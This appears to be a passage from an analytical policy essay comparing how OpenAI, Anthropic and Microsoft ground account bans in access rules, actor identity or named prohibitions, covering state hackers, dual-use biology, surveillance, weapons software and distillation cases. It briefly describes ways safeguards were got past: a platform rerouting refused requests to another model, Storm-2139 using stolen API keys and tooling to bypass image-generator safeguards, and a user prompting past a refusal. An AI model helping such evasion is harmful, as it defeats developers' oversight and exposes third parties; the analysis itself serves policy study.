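| Anthropic, dating apps, September 2026 | Evading the Supported Regions Policy and the Usage Policy | A (access rule) |
| Anthropic, cyber chapter, September 2026 | None | D |

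GTG-1002 has no separate row. Guru and colleagues compare it with the other users in their sample, which suggests that the sample includes it. If so, it gets the same B as those users.

The grades are higher for scams than for hacking, perhaps because scam victims are members of the public. A reader who has just lost money to a fake lawyer may want to know that OpenAI forbids this kind of scam. The main audience for the cyber cases is security professionals, who want technical details that help them recognize the same attacker, and Anthropic supplies many of those.

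As with influence operations, only the bans that OpenAI imposed before it rewrote its rules in October 2025 could have depended on a general harm clause. Even without that clause and the rule against distributing output to harm others, the earlier rules required users to obey the law. Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are crimes almost everywhere, so that requirement would have supported the bans on scammers, fake applicants and malware authors.

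The accounts linked to Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda are a partial exception. Some users wanted help with attacks, such as a script for guessing passwords. Others asked for publicly available information about American military communications, or for advice on firewalls and installing software. These last requests are not obviously illegal, and a student or a network engineer might make them. OpenAI tied the activity to the two groups through the infrastructure they used, and disabled all the associated accounts. For an account that made only harmless requests, that connection may have been the reason for the ban.

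## Bans based on who the user is or how they got access

An actor-based ban depends on who the user is rather than what they asked the model to do. For example, if OpenAI closes an account because its user belongs to a state hacking group, the ban is actor-based even if the user only asked ChatGPT an ordinary question, such as how to set up a firewall. Users can also lose an account for breaking access rules, which govern who may use a service, from where and by what means, even if every conversation was innocent.

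In both situations, the investigator only needs to establish a fact about the user, such as their employer or location, and doesn't have to decide whether a request was harmful. Someone has usually thought about harm earlier, such as a security team that began tracking the group because of its past break-ins, or a company that excluded a country after considering the risks of serving it. This could explain why companies seldom seem to need a general harm clause, since they can already ban many of the people they most want to remove for another reason.

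### State hackers with ordinary questions

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five government-linked hacking groups had been using OpenAI's models. Two were Chinese, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had terminated their accounts. The hackers had mostly wanted translations, public information and help with basic code.

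Microsoft described each group in a longer post on the same day. Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar and got help with simple scripts. Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, asked about intelligence agencies and notable people, much as it might have used a search engine. The model refused when the group asked for code that could have been malicious. The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Neither company had seen a particularly new kind of attack.

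Microsoft started from online infrastructure it already associated with the groups and passed its findings to OpenAI. It was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of which worked for states. The investigators therefore probably knew who these users were before they considered whether any request was harmful.

Microsoft also announced four principles for dealing with such users. Under the first, it will take measures such as disabling accounts or limiting access when it detects an "identified malicious threat actor" using its AI services. The principle covers state hacking groups, groups that run long-term manipulation campaigns, and the criminal syndicates that Microsoft tracks, whatever they ask the model to do. The other principles commit Microsoft to notifying other AI providers, exchanging information with them and others, and telling the public what it has done. A provider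 that receives a warning is supposed to check it and then act under its own policies, so Microsoft's label alone does not determine what happens to an account at OpenAI.

Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the company did not want known threat actors to have its AI, even if they had broken no law and kept to its terms (Insurance Journal, 2024). He said the hackers had been using the technology "like any other user", and defended the ban on the grounds that AI was new and very powerful.

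Microsoft did not extend the ban to its search engine, Bing. A Russian officer could therefore ask Bing the same question about radar without breaching the ban, which suggests that Microsoft objected to the officer rather than the question.

The principles describe what Microsoft will do, so a customer cannot break them. They resemble OpenAI's discretion clause in this respect, though they cover a much smaller group of people. Microsoft published them on the day it disclosed the bans, too late to warn the hackers. The grades for citation don't fit Burt's explanation well either. He openly gave the reason for the bans, but that reason was not a rule, and he explicitly did not rely on one.

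OpenAI explained its own bans differently. It gave the groups' conduct as the reason, writing that they had "sought to use AI services in support of malicious cyber activities", so its explanation gets a B. OpenAI cited no rule. Its post began by saying that people sometimes abuse its tools "to harm others", but only to introduce the subject of state hackers. A reader could take the phrase as a reference to OpenAI's general rule against harming others, which had probably been in force for five weeks.

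The general rule was probably not decisive for the groups that wrote phishing emails, because those emails were also attempted fraud. But Forest Blizzard researched satellite communications, which is legal and harms nobody directly, though the research may have been useful to Russian forces in Ukraine. If the hackers were in Russia, OpenAI could have relied on its country restrictions. If they were somewhere OpenAI offers its services, their membership of Forest Blizzard may have been the only strong reason to close an account used only for this research. Neither company disclosed where the users were or how many accounts it had suspended.

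### Excluded countries and their companies

Anthropic restricted access by location before it extended its Supported Regions Policy in 2025. Its commercial terms (Anthropic, 2024) already limited customers to "the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". Individual users also accept the policy under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which list it separately from the rules on acceptable use. The excluded countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

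Since September 2025 Anthropic has also excluded any organization in which companies from unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. For example, a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in France may not use Claude for any purpose, including payroll. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies".

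Excluding Chinese-owned firms is still a judgment about harm, but Anthropic made it once, for a whole class of customers. Anthropic also had aims besides preventing misuse. It wrote that excluded companies could use its models to improve their own AI and compete with American firms, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted to stop a US adversary from advancing in AI. A general harm clause would be an odd basis for excluding a company because it might build better AI.

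An access rule is easier to apply than a harm clause when the relevant facts are available, because an investigator can check a customer's ownership and location but has to interpret what they wrote to show that they meant to hurt someone. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. They also let Anthropic suspend, without proof, a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the region rule. But people who know they are excluded hide where they are, sometimes successfully. For example, OpenAI never established where its fake job applicants were.

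OpenAI has a similar list of supported countries but seems less likely to cite it as a reason for a ban. When it banned the accounts that had posed as Americans worried about data centers, it mentioned its restriction on China but said the reason was their covert influence operation. Anthropic cited its region rule against the dating app studio and the Iranian surveillance units, and in some of its weapons cases.

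The difference may be partly one of style, since both companies could often have cited either kind of rule.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of dual-use biological research, meaning research that could serve medicine or help someone make a weapon. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because the people involved were working scientists, and it wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm". It still banned the accounts and placed the cases in a chapter on biological misuse.

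In the fourth case, a researcher with state support was working toward new medicines, but parts of the work could also have helped someone make harmful substances. Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 "for unsupported region evasion". In the fifth, a researcher in a national program used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep some descriptions vague. Anthropic wrote that it had banned "both accounts" that month for violating its Supported Regions Policy. "Both" could mean two accounts in the fifth case or one in each of these two cases. Either way, Anthropic cited the region rule in both cases, so both are marked A (access rule).

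Anthropic's safety classifier for biology had let most of this work through. Anthropic wrote that this was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from learning to make known weapons, and these users were experts exploring something new. A stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate medical research. Anthropic could not reliably judge the researchers' intent from the conversations, but it could tell that they were in an unsupported region.

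On the published facts, access rules probably decided the fourth researcher's ban, which is an unusual result under the strike-out test (whether any other rule would have supported the ban). Without the region rule, Anthropic would have had to argue that the researcher broke its prohibition on developing weapons. That would have required a very wide reading, given the medical purpose and Anthropic's own statement about intent. Anthropic identified no law that the research itself broke. The commercial terms also restrict access under American export and sanctions law, but that would be another access rule, not a judgment about the research. Access rules also seem to have decided the fifth case.

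The other three cases are less clear. Anthropic didn't cite a specific rule for any one of them, but it wrote at the start of the chapter that the users had evaded its regional controls and obscured the purpose of their research. It then reported banning them, which is enough for a B.

The first case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic was concerned about both the proposed research and a military institute's role in it. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions in unsupported regions. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

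The second case involved one researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic considered the planned experiments dangerous, so a broad reading of its weapons rule might have supported this ban even without the region rule.

In the third case, a reseller was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. One of them used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid unapproved resale, so the resale alone was enough for a ban, whatever the customers were studying. Closing such an account also cuts off any customers who were doing nothing worrying.

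Anthropic's reasons for investigating the first case suggest that it was at least partly concerned about harm. The same concern may explain why it wrote a chapter on biology, since evading a regional block is no more serious when a biologist does it. Anthropic's motive for the bans in the last two cases may therefore differ from the ground it cited. But it may ban every user it finds in an excluded region, in which case the biology explains only why it published these cases.

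### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many people were involved or whether it banned them.

Which accounts Anthropic closed next would help explain how it uses the region rule. If it closed every account it could link to an excluded region, it was enforcing the rule as written, and scientists doing harmless work lost access too. If it closed only the accounts whose research worried it, it was using a judgment about harm to choose among people who had all broken the same rule. In that case, the region rule would have justified a decision made on other grounds, much as a general harm clause might.

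It is unclear from the report which of these happened. In the sweep, location was a poor predictor of harm, even among users with ties to institutions that Anthropic regards as adversarial. Excluded scientists in this sample were more likely to be doing ordinary research than anything dangerous.

Anthropic proposes checking users more. It concluded from the last two cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users, which would take account of their institutions. A researcher's identity would then partly determine which questions they could ask. This would extend access rules to scientists in supported countries, and Anthropic could admit legitimate researchers without judging the danger of each request from its wording alone.

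### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

Microsoft alleges that a network of people it calls Storm-2139 used its AI services with other customers' credentials. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was generating prohibited content with several customers' API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid account. The customers included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

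According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the network built software that used the stolen keys to reach OpenAI's image generator through Microsoft's cloud and get around the safeguards. Its users made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into people who created the tools, people who supplied them (often at different prices), and people who used them to make images.

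Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Steven Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had revoked the network's access and, with the court's permission, seized a website central to it. He also wrote that the activity violated American law, Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct. In February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are Microsoft's allegations, not court findings.

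In the complaint, Microsoft described its code of conduct as prohibiting the use of its AI for content "in ways that can inflict harm on individuals or society". The broad clause in the 2023 code therefore seems to have survived the change of name, at least until February 2025. Microsoft then listed specific prohibitions, including one on sexually explicit content. That prohibition covered the images of celebrities, so Microsoft did not need the general clause for them.

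Nor did it sue for a breach of either rule. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) lists the legal claims, none of which is for breach of contract:

- breaking into protected computers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- getting around technical protections on copyrighted software, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act
- false designation of origin, under the Lanham Act, a trademark law
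- racketeering, including wire fraud and fraud with access devices
- trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) and tortious interference, under Virginia law

Someone who gets access with a stolen key may never have accepted Microsoft's terms, which would complicate a contract claim. Microsoft instead based its claims on statutes and property law, and used the code of conduct to explain what the defendants had done wrong.

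The best evidence that access mattered apart from harm is Microsoft's treatment of three unnamed defendants, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft alleged that they had gained unlawful access but "did not appear to use that access" to make anything that violated its terms. It still brought the same computer fraud and copyright claims against them as against the people who had made abusive images.

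To bring its computer fraud claim, Microsoft alleged a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It counted the cost of its own investigation and pointed to the value of the services the defendants had taken. It did not count harm to the people in the images, so the same claim applied to the three defendants who had made no prohibited content and caused no such harm.

Microsoft treats its real customers more leniently than threat actors. It said in the complaint that it emails customers when it confirms abuse on their accounts and typically gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or repeated. Its principles on threat actors mention no such chance. A customer accused of making harmful content may have a good explanation, such as an employee's misuse or a misunderstood request, but a person with a stolen key is much less likely to have one.

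### Verified users in supported countries

The table gives the stated ground for each of these decisions and any other rule that might have supported it. The last row covers the network's loss of access rather than the lawsuit, because a lawsuit is not a ban.

| Case | Stated ground | Grade | Other possible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, five hacking groups, February 2024 | Who the users were | None fits | Rules against the phishing that some groups attempted |
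| OpenAI, the same five groups | Support for malicious cyber activity | B | Country restrictions, depending on location |
| Anthropic, first three biology cases | Evading regional controls and obscuring the research | B | Resale ban in at least the third case; weapons rule in the second, on a wide reading |
| Anthropic, last two biology cases | Evading or violating region limits | A (access rule) | None apparent outside the access rules |
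| Microsoft, Storm-2139 | Acceptable Use Policy, code of conduct and American law | A | Theft of credentials, even without prohibited content |

Access rules let developers ban some users whom one might expect them to ban under a general harm clause. Anthropic used its region rule to ban scientists whose research worried it, without having to show that anyone was making a weapon. It could have done the same if their research had posed a danger that nobody had thought to include in a usage policy.

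In these cases the access rule was also more useful than a general harm clause would have been. To ban the fourth researcher for causing harm, Anthropic would have had to accuse the researcher of causing it, which it expressly declined to do. Microsoft's wording is broader and covers content that *can* do harm, but even under that wording Anthropic would have had to explain why it forbade this medical research when so much other research could also help someone do harm.

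However, access rules were an additional but unnecessary ground for banning most of the scammers, hackers and influence operations in the published reports. A romance scammer in an unsupported country, for example, also breaks the rule against fraud. The idea that access rules replace general harm clauses is most convincing for dual-use work by excluded users, when the company cannot tell whether the work is harmful.

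Developers can't use location as grounds for banning users in supported countries. The Philippine marketing company behind High Five and the French agency with the fake news sites were both in supported countries. If either had caused a harm that no named prohibition described, the developer would have needed grounds other than location to ban it.

An actor-based ban can apply to a user in a supported country, but only if the company already regards that person as a threat. The man who sends his town council 400 letters a week is not a state hacker or a member of a crime syndicate, and he signs his own name. A company could start tracking him because of the letters and then ban him as a known threat actor. But his only offense would be the harm the letters caused, so the label would serve as a general harm clause. Microsoft's principles let the company decide whom to track, though all the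 groups it profiled in 2024 had a history of hacking apart from their AI use.

Anthropic's commercial terms also let it end a business customer's contract "for convenience", without any breach, if it gives 30 days' notice. So although its Usage Policy requires at least a suspected violation, the contract gives Anthropic a discretionary power somewhat like OpenAI's, though slower to take effect.

Suppose a verified Canadian company offers a free companion app and tells everyone that the companions are bots. Some lonely users become so dependent on them that they stop seeing their friends. No named prohibition covers what the company has done, the region rule does not apply, and the company is not on any list of threat actors. Anthropic could end the contract for convenience, but the app could keep running on Claude for another month unless Anthropic found some other ground to suspend it immediately,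 such as a suspected breach or a risk to its own services.

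## Misuse that seemed to have no rule: surveillance, weapons work and distillation

In 2026 Anthropic banned accounts for misuse that sounds too new for an existing rule to cover. A consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for an entire country, a team was programming a swarm of attack drones, and Chinese companies had trained their own models on Claude's answers. If a developer ever had to fall back on a general harm clause, it was probably in cases like these. Whether Anthropic had to depends first on what its policies said at the time.

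### Rules that date from 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from September 15, 2023, already covered all three subjects. Users could not "target or track a person's location, behavior, or communication without their consent", design weapons, or use Claude's answers to train an AI model. The training rule had no exceptions, so on a literal reading it barred a hobbyist from training a spam filter on a few hundred of Claude's replies.

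The June 2024 version limited the training rule to unauthorized use. Anthropic also replaced "behavior" with "emotional state" in the tracking rule and dropped a separate rule that had barred businesses from gathering information on people to track them or report on their identity. The last two changes made the policy slightly weaker against someone who compiles files on people from their public posts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to allow such files. When Anthropic revised the policy again in September 2025, it presented the surveillance changes as a matter of wording.

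Anthropic's weapons rule had grown longer by September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces the clause from that month's version, which was in force when Anthropic imposed the 2026 bans. The clause forbade users to design or illegally acquire weapons, to develop ways of delivering them, and to "circumvent regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors".

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, after all of these bans, explicitly forbids building surveillance tools, writing targeting software, and "model distillation". A reader could easily mistake the added detail for a new prohibition. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* states that the policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", although ConductAtlas' copy of the previous version also contains a weapons ban. Anyone who relied on the summary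 would conclude that Anthropic had banned the drone team without a rule to support it.

### OpenAI and the designers of monitoring tools

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned people who were designing a social media listening tool. According to Nimmo and colleagues, these users claimed the tool was for the Chinese security forces. OpenAI cited its prohibition on unauthorized monitoring of individuals, so the case gets an A, the grade for a ban with a named rule.

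That October, Nimmo and colleagues described more accounts, whose users appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would search six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people it classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government had used either tool.

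OpenAI said the accounts "violated our policies on national security uses". This gets a B, like Anthropic's reference to the "cyber-related parts" of its policy, because it identifies a subject but no rule. The phrase links to a page about OpenAI's approach to AI and national security, which is separate from the usage policy. The November 2026 usage policy requires approval for national security work, but it is unclear which clause OpenAI had in mind in 2025.

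The monitoring rule that OpenAI had cited in February was the obvious one to apply. Writing a proposal or a sales brochure isn't itself monitoring, so the rule applies only if it also covers people who help plan the monitoring. OpenAI had already read it that way in the February case, which also concerned design. Its general rule against harming others was probably still in force in October, but OpenAI didn't need it for these two users. If they connected from China, as one of them may have done through a VPN, its country restrictions would also have been enough.

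Other users in the same group made requests closer to ordinary research. One asked who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information. A third asked for daily summaries of breaking news relevant to China, including on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday.

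A foreign correspondent might ask for the same summaries. The monitoring rule does not cover them on any normal reading, because following the news is not monitoring a person. A general harm clause would have helped little, because OpenAI would have had to explain whom a news summary hurts. The ban makes sense mainly because of who the user appeared to work for. If the user was outside China, OpenAI could rely on its national security policies, whatever they covered, and otherwise only on its own discretion.

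### A surveillance vendor with a product in its pilot stage

In June 2026, Anthropic shut down GTG-54009, a commercial profiling platform that seems to have belonged to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which sells intelligence tools and has Israeli and Singaporean connections. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each. The platform had six demographic groups, including clerical, military and diaspora, and it turned the results into briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government documents.

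In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure found in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private chat groups and then compromise people's devices. Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used these later stages against real targets before the ban.

Anthropic did not cite its region rule in this case, so the ban rests on what the user did. It cited its prohibitions on coordinated inauthentic behavior and on surveillance, which it described as including "profiling, scoring, and building dossiers on activists, journalists, and political dissidents". That description is more specific than the older policies. The 2024 text has a rule on tracking people and another on scoring them for trustworthiness or social behavior, but it doesn't mention dossiers, activists or journalists. The text that Anthropic announced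 in October 2026, a month after it described this case, does mention dossiers. A suspicious reader might say Anthropic had explained an old ban in the language of a rule it was about to publish.

The old rule was enough, though, because the platform mapped where people were without asking them, which is close to the plain meaning of tracking "a person's physical location". Three months before the ban, Anthropic had also warned users on its help page about agents not to monitor people or build profiles of them. Even without the surveillance rule, the user's stock of fake accounts would have broken the rules on false personas, although this ground is a little weaker because the accounts were apparently for later use.

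### The interception system in Mali

The old surveillance rule fits GTG-50027 less well. This consultant, probably based in Bamako, built a system called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service and used Claude for most of the engineering. The system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects calls and messages, recognizes a voice when it moves to another SIM card, flags people who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. An officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model.

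Malian law requires a court order to disclose some surveillance records. According to Anthropic, the consultant designed the system to get around this and had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes the dossiers.

This case gets a B, like the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, because Anthropic cited only the two rules it named for the whole surveillance chapter.

As far as the published account shows, the consultant wrote software that others would use to track people but, unlike the Iranian unit with the browser extension (GTG-34007), did not also use it. On a narrow reading, the surveillance rule in force at the time did not cover writing such software.

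Other rules could have supported the ban. The 2024 text covers anyone who "facilitates" illegal activity as well as anyone who engages in it, and software that skips a required court order helps its users break the law. But the customer was a state agency, which might claim that the law allows it to act without the order. The 2024 text also forbids collecting private information without permission and gives biometric data as an example, which seems to cover a system that identifies phone users by voice. Each reading has to be argued for, but neither depends on a rule against harm in general.

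The ban interrupted the design work but did little for the people under surveillance. The service runs Lakana 360 on its own computers with a local language model, so Anthropic could not affect the deployed system.

### "Civil liberties and human rights"

In the introduction to the surveillance chapter, Anthropic wrote that its policy prohibits people from using its services to "violate individuals' civil liberties and human rights". This prohibition, one of two in the introduction, would have covered the Malian consultant without any argument about the difference between building and tracking. It is the closest to a general harm clause of all the grounds cited in the published cases, because it prohibits a result, whatever the method.

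Much of the surveillance in the chapter was official work that local law may well have allowed. A ban on illegal use would not cover such work, but a human rights standard can apply even when the user's government permits it.

Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to contain the prohibition in this form. In the 2023 and 2024 texts, the words appear only as a condition on an exception that let law enforcement agencies use Claude to look for missing persons, provided they did not violate anyone's "liberty, civil liberties, or human rights". In the 2026 text, the words again cover only law enforcement applications. Gizmodo reports that the matching section of the 2025 policy had the heading "Criminal Justice, Censorship, Surveillance, or Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". The words therefore probably had a similarly narrow role when Anthropic imposed these bans.

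Only the 2023 policy had a broader rule, which forbade users to "violate any natural person's rights, including privacy rights". In June 2024 Anthropic narrowed the rule to privacy rights.

Anthropic was most likely summarizing a section of its policy for general readers and chose its words loosely. An intelligence service's phone-monitoring system might also count as a law enforcement application if the term is read broadly. Taken literally, however, the sentence describes a wider rule than the one in the contract. Even that wider rule would cover only violations of civil liberties, and not other harms such as the betting company's messages to recovering gamblers.

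Anthropic could have banned the Chinese users in the chapter without a general harm clause. In one case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive interviews or close monitoring. A state security bureau in the same group asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another operation, GTG-14020, compiled files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church and members of Tibetan Buddhist organizations, and noted what might give officials leverage over each person. All of this is tracking people without their consent. The users also seemed to be in China, where the region rule applied, though Anthropic did not cite that rule.

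GTG-14022, probably a government contractor, is slightly harder to match to a rule. It had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and score them for political sensitivity, which is not the same as tracking people. A rule Anthropic added in 2024 against identifying content for a government to censor may apply. GTG-14022 differs from the ChatGPT user who wanted the day's news because it also catalogued individual dissidents, and some of its documents recommended action that only a state could take.

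### An old rule for new weapons cases

Anthropic introduced its weapons chapter by saying it had identified "new categories of threat actors". These categories were new to its threat reports, but its ban on designing weapons was already more than two years old when the reporting period began.

Four of the six cases involved software for weapons. A cell in northern Yemen worked on guidance software for a rocket and two missile programs. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. A user whom Anthropic connected to a Chinese defense manufacturer drafted a specification and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another user in China built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.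 The Russian drone team designed software that could select a target, including a person, and order detonation with no human involved.

Anthropic named the rules it applied only in the torpedo case, GTG-17001. It cited the Supported Regions Policy and the Usage Policy, "which prohibits weapons design and development", so this ban gets an A. The other three bans get a B because the chapter's introduction describes developing weapons software as a violation.

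Software that steers a missile is part of the missile's design, so the old rule easily covers the Yemeni and Russian work. It covers the jamming suite less clearly, because it concerned weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", and a program that ranks radar sites is arguably a planning tool. But the surveillance rule in both the 2024 and the 2026 text also forbids "battlefield management", which describes the suite well. The 2026 text removes most of the doubt by naming software for targeting and fire control.

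The drone case also includes bans that the weapons rule cannot explain. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. It presumably banned all nine, because "disrupted" in these four cases means that Anthropic banned every account it could link to the actor. The weapons rule covers the ninth account. The other eight broke the region rule if their users were in Russia with the rest of the team, and that is probably why Anthropic banned them.

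### Buying goods and reading about weapons

The remaining two cases in the chapter involved no design work. In GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defense customers. The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The same user had a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. Claude helped find intermediaries in third countries and draft emails that disguised who would receive the goods. In briefings, the user told a superior that the aim was to avoid European trade controls.

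Anthropic cited violations of its Usage Policy and its Supported Regions Policy but did not say which part of the Usage Policy had been violated. The case therefore gets an A for the access rule alone.

If the user had been in a supported country, the weapons clause would have been hard to apply. It covered people who evade regulatory controls to acquire weapons "or their precursors". A magnetometer is not a weapon, and "precursor" usually means an ingredient of a chemical or an explosive. The 2026 version adds export controls, but still only for weapons, so Anthropic has not clearly closed this gap.

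Other rules fit better. The emails misled suppliers, which a rule against deceptive information covers. The illegality clause might apply too, although someone in Moscow can evade European controls without breaking Russian law. An investigator could therefore have cited a named rule, but for lying to a supplier, when the worry was presumably that the Russian military would get the goods. Anthropic also noted that price requests, tender documents and supplier searches look ordinary individually, which makes such cases hard to find.

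An investigator has even less to go on in GTG-17003. The user, who was in China, claimed to be a defense intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, the user had Claude gather public information about directed-energy weapons, which attack with microwaves or other concentrated energy. The work included public disclosure requests to a foreign military program office, an attempt to identify the supplier of one component, and a 23-page report for senior officials.

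Anthropic judged that the user wanted to reverse-engineer a weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. It then wrote that it had "detected and banned the account" and gave no reason. The ban gets a C because the chapter's introduction says only that Anthropic bans accounts that violate its policies.

Apart from the region rule, no named prohibition fits this case on an ordinary reading. The user did not design or buy anything and, as far as the published account shows, did not steal anything. To apply the weapons rule, Anthropic would have to treat research that may later help an engineer as part of the engineering. Under that reading, a reporter for a defense magazine in London who wrote about the same weapon from the same sources would also break the rule, since weapons engineers may read her article. The region rule therefore probably decided this ban, as it seems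 to have decided the last two biology cases.

A case in the surveillance chapter suggests that the other rules didn't miss the user only because the information was public. Another user, the Iran-linked GTG-30005, also worked from public data, but compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces, including a list of personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. That work fits both "battlefield management" and tracking people without their consent. The rules covered it because of what GTG-30005 was doing with the information.

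### Training a rival model

A general harm clause fits distillation poorly because the main victim is the developer and the loss is mostly commercial. A company that tells customers not to harm "others" probably doesn't mean itself. This may be why rules about training models appeared so early.

The companies have explained their objections to distillation differently. In its February 2026 tracker, Google called it a form of intellectual property theft that violates its terms of service. Google's list of prohibited uses doesn't mention training models, so the contractual basis for a ban is the terms of service. The intellectual property argument is less certain because it isn't clear that anyone owns a model's answers. That uncertainty would matter in a lawsuit but hardly affects a ban, which requires only a violation of the terms.

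OpenAI's terms of use have long forbidden customers from using its output to develop competing models, and its November 2026 usage policy clarified the rules on model training. The company has given only a weekly total of the accounts it acts against, so outsiders cannot tell which rule led to a particular ban.

Anthropic emphasized fraud. It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization, and says such campaigns typically rely on fake accounts and stolen credit cards and credentials. Its September 2026 report covers seven Chinese AI companies. The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, while Xiaomi's involved about 400,000 over 20 days.

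Anthropic did not cite the training rule it has had since 2023. It wrote that it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign "or other unauthorized use of Claude", which is enough for a B. It may have stressed fraud because everyone recognizes stolen credit cards as a problem, while many readers would see nothing wrong with learning from a product they have paid for. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate training method.

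Either ground would have been enough for most of these bans. Without the training rule, Anthropic could still have banned the accounts for being fake and for evading regional limits. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and that move also broke the rule against evading a ban. Anthropic would need the training rule only in a simpler case, such as a Canadian company that pays for Claude under its own name and trains a model on the answers without asking. Because that company hides nothing, it would not meet Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, but it would still break the training rule.

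Some of the conduct in the chapter is reselling access or buying transcripts rather than training. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the customers' conversations. Unlike the 2024 policy, the 2026 policy has an item on unauthorized resale, but Anthropic's commercial terms already prohibited resale without approval. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could take action against SenseTime because it also used Claude directly, whereas a company that only bought transcripts would have no account to close.

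Moonshot also harmed its own customers. Over ten days it passed almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they uploaded surveillance camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The request went to Claude. Exposing customers' data is a separate harm from distillation, but the rules on private information and on misleading people cover it.

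### Which bans had a named rule behind them

The table dates each ban as precisely as the company disclosed. "By August 2026" means that Anthropic gave only the period its report covers.

| Case | Date of ban | Cited ground and grade | Named prohibition at the time | Later amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, social media listening tool | Reported February 2025 | Unauthorized monitoring (A) | Yes, the rule cited | Policy rewritten October 2025 |
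| OpenAI, users linked to Chinese government entities | Reported October 2025 | "Policies on national security uses" (B) | Yes for the monitoring tools; doubtful for the news summaries | National security approval clarified November 2026 |
| Anthropic, profiling platform (GTG-54009) | June 2026 | Surveillance and coordinated inauthentic behavior (A) | Yes, tracking without consent, since September 2023 | Dossiers and online activity named November 2026 |
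| Anthropic, Malian interception system (GTG-50027) | January to July 2026 | Surveillance and civil liberties, cited for the whole chapter (B) | Yes on a wide reading; privacy and illegality rules otherwise | Building surveillance tools named November 2026 |
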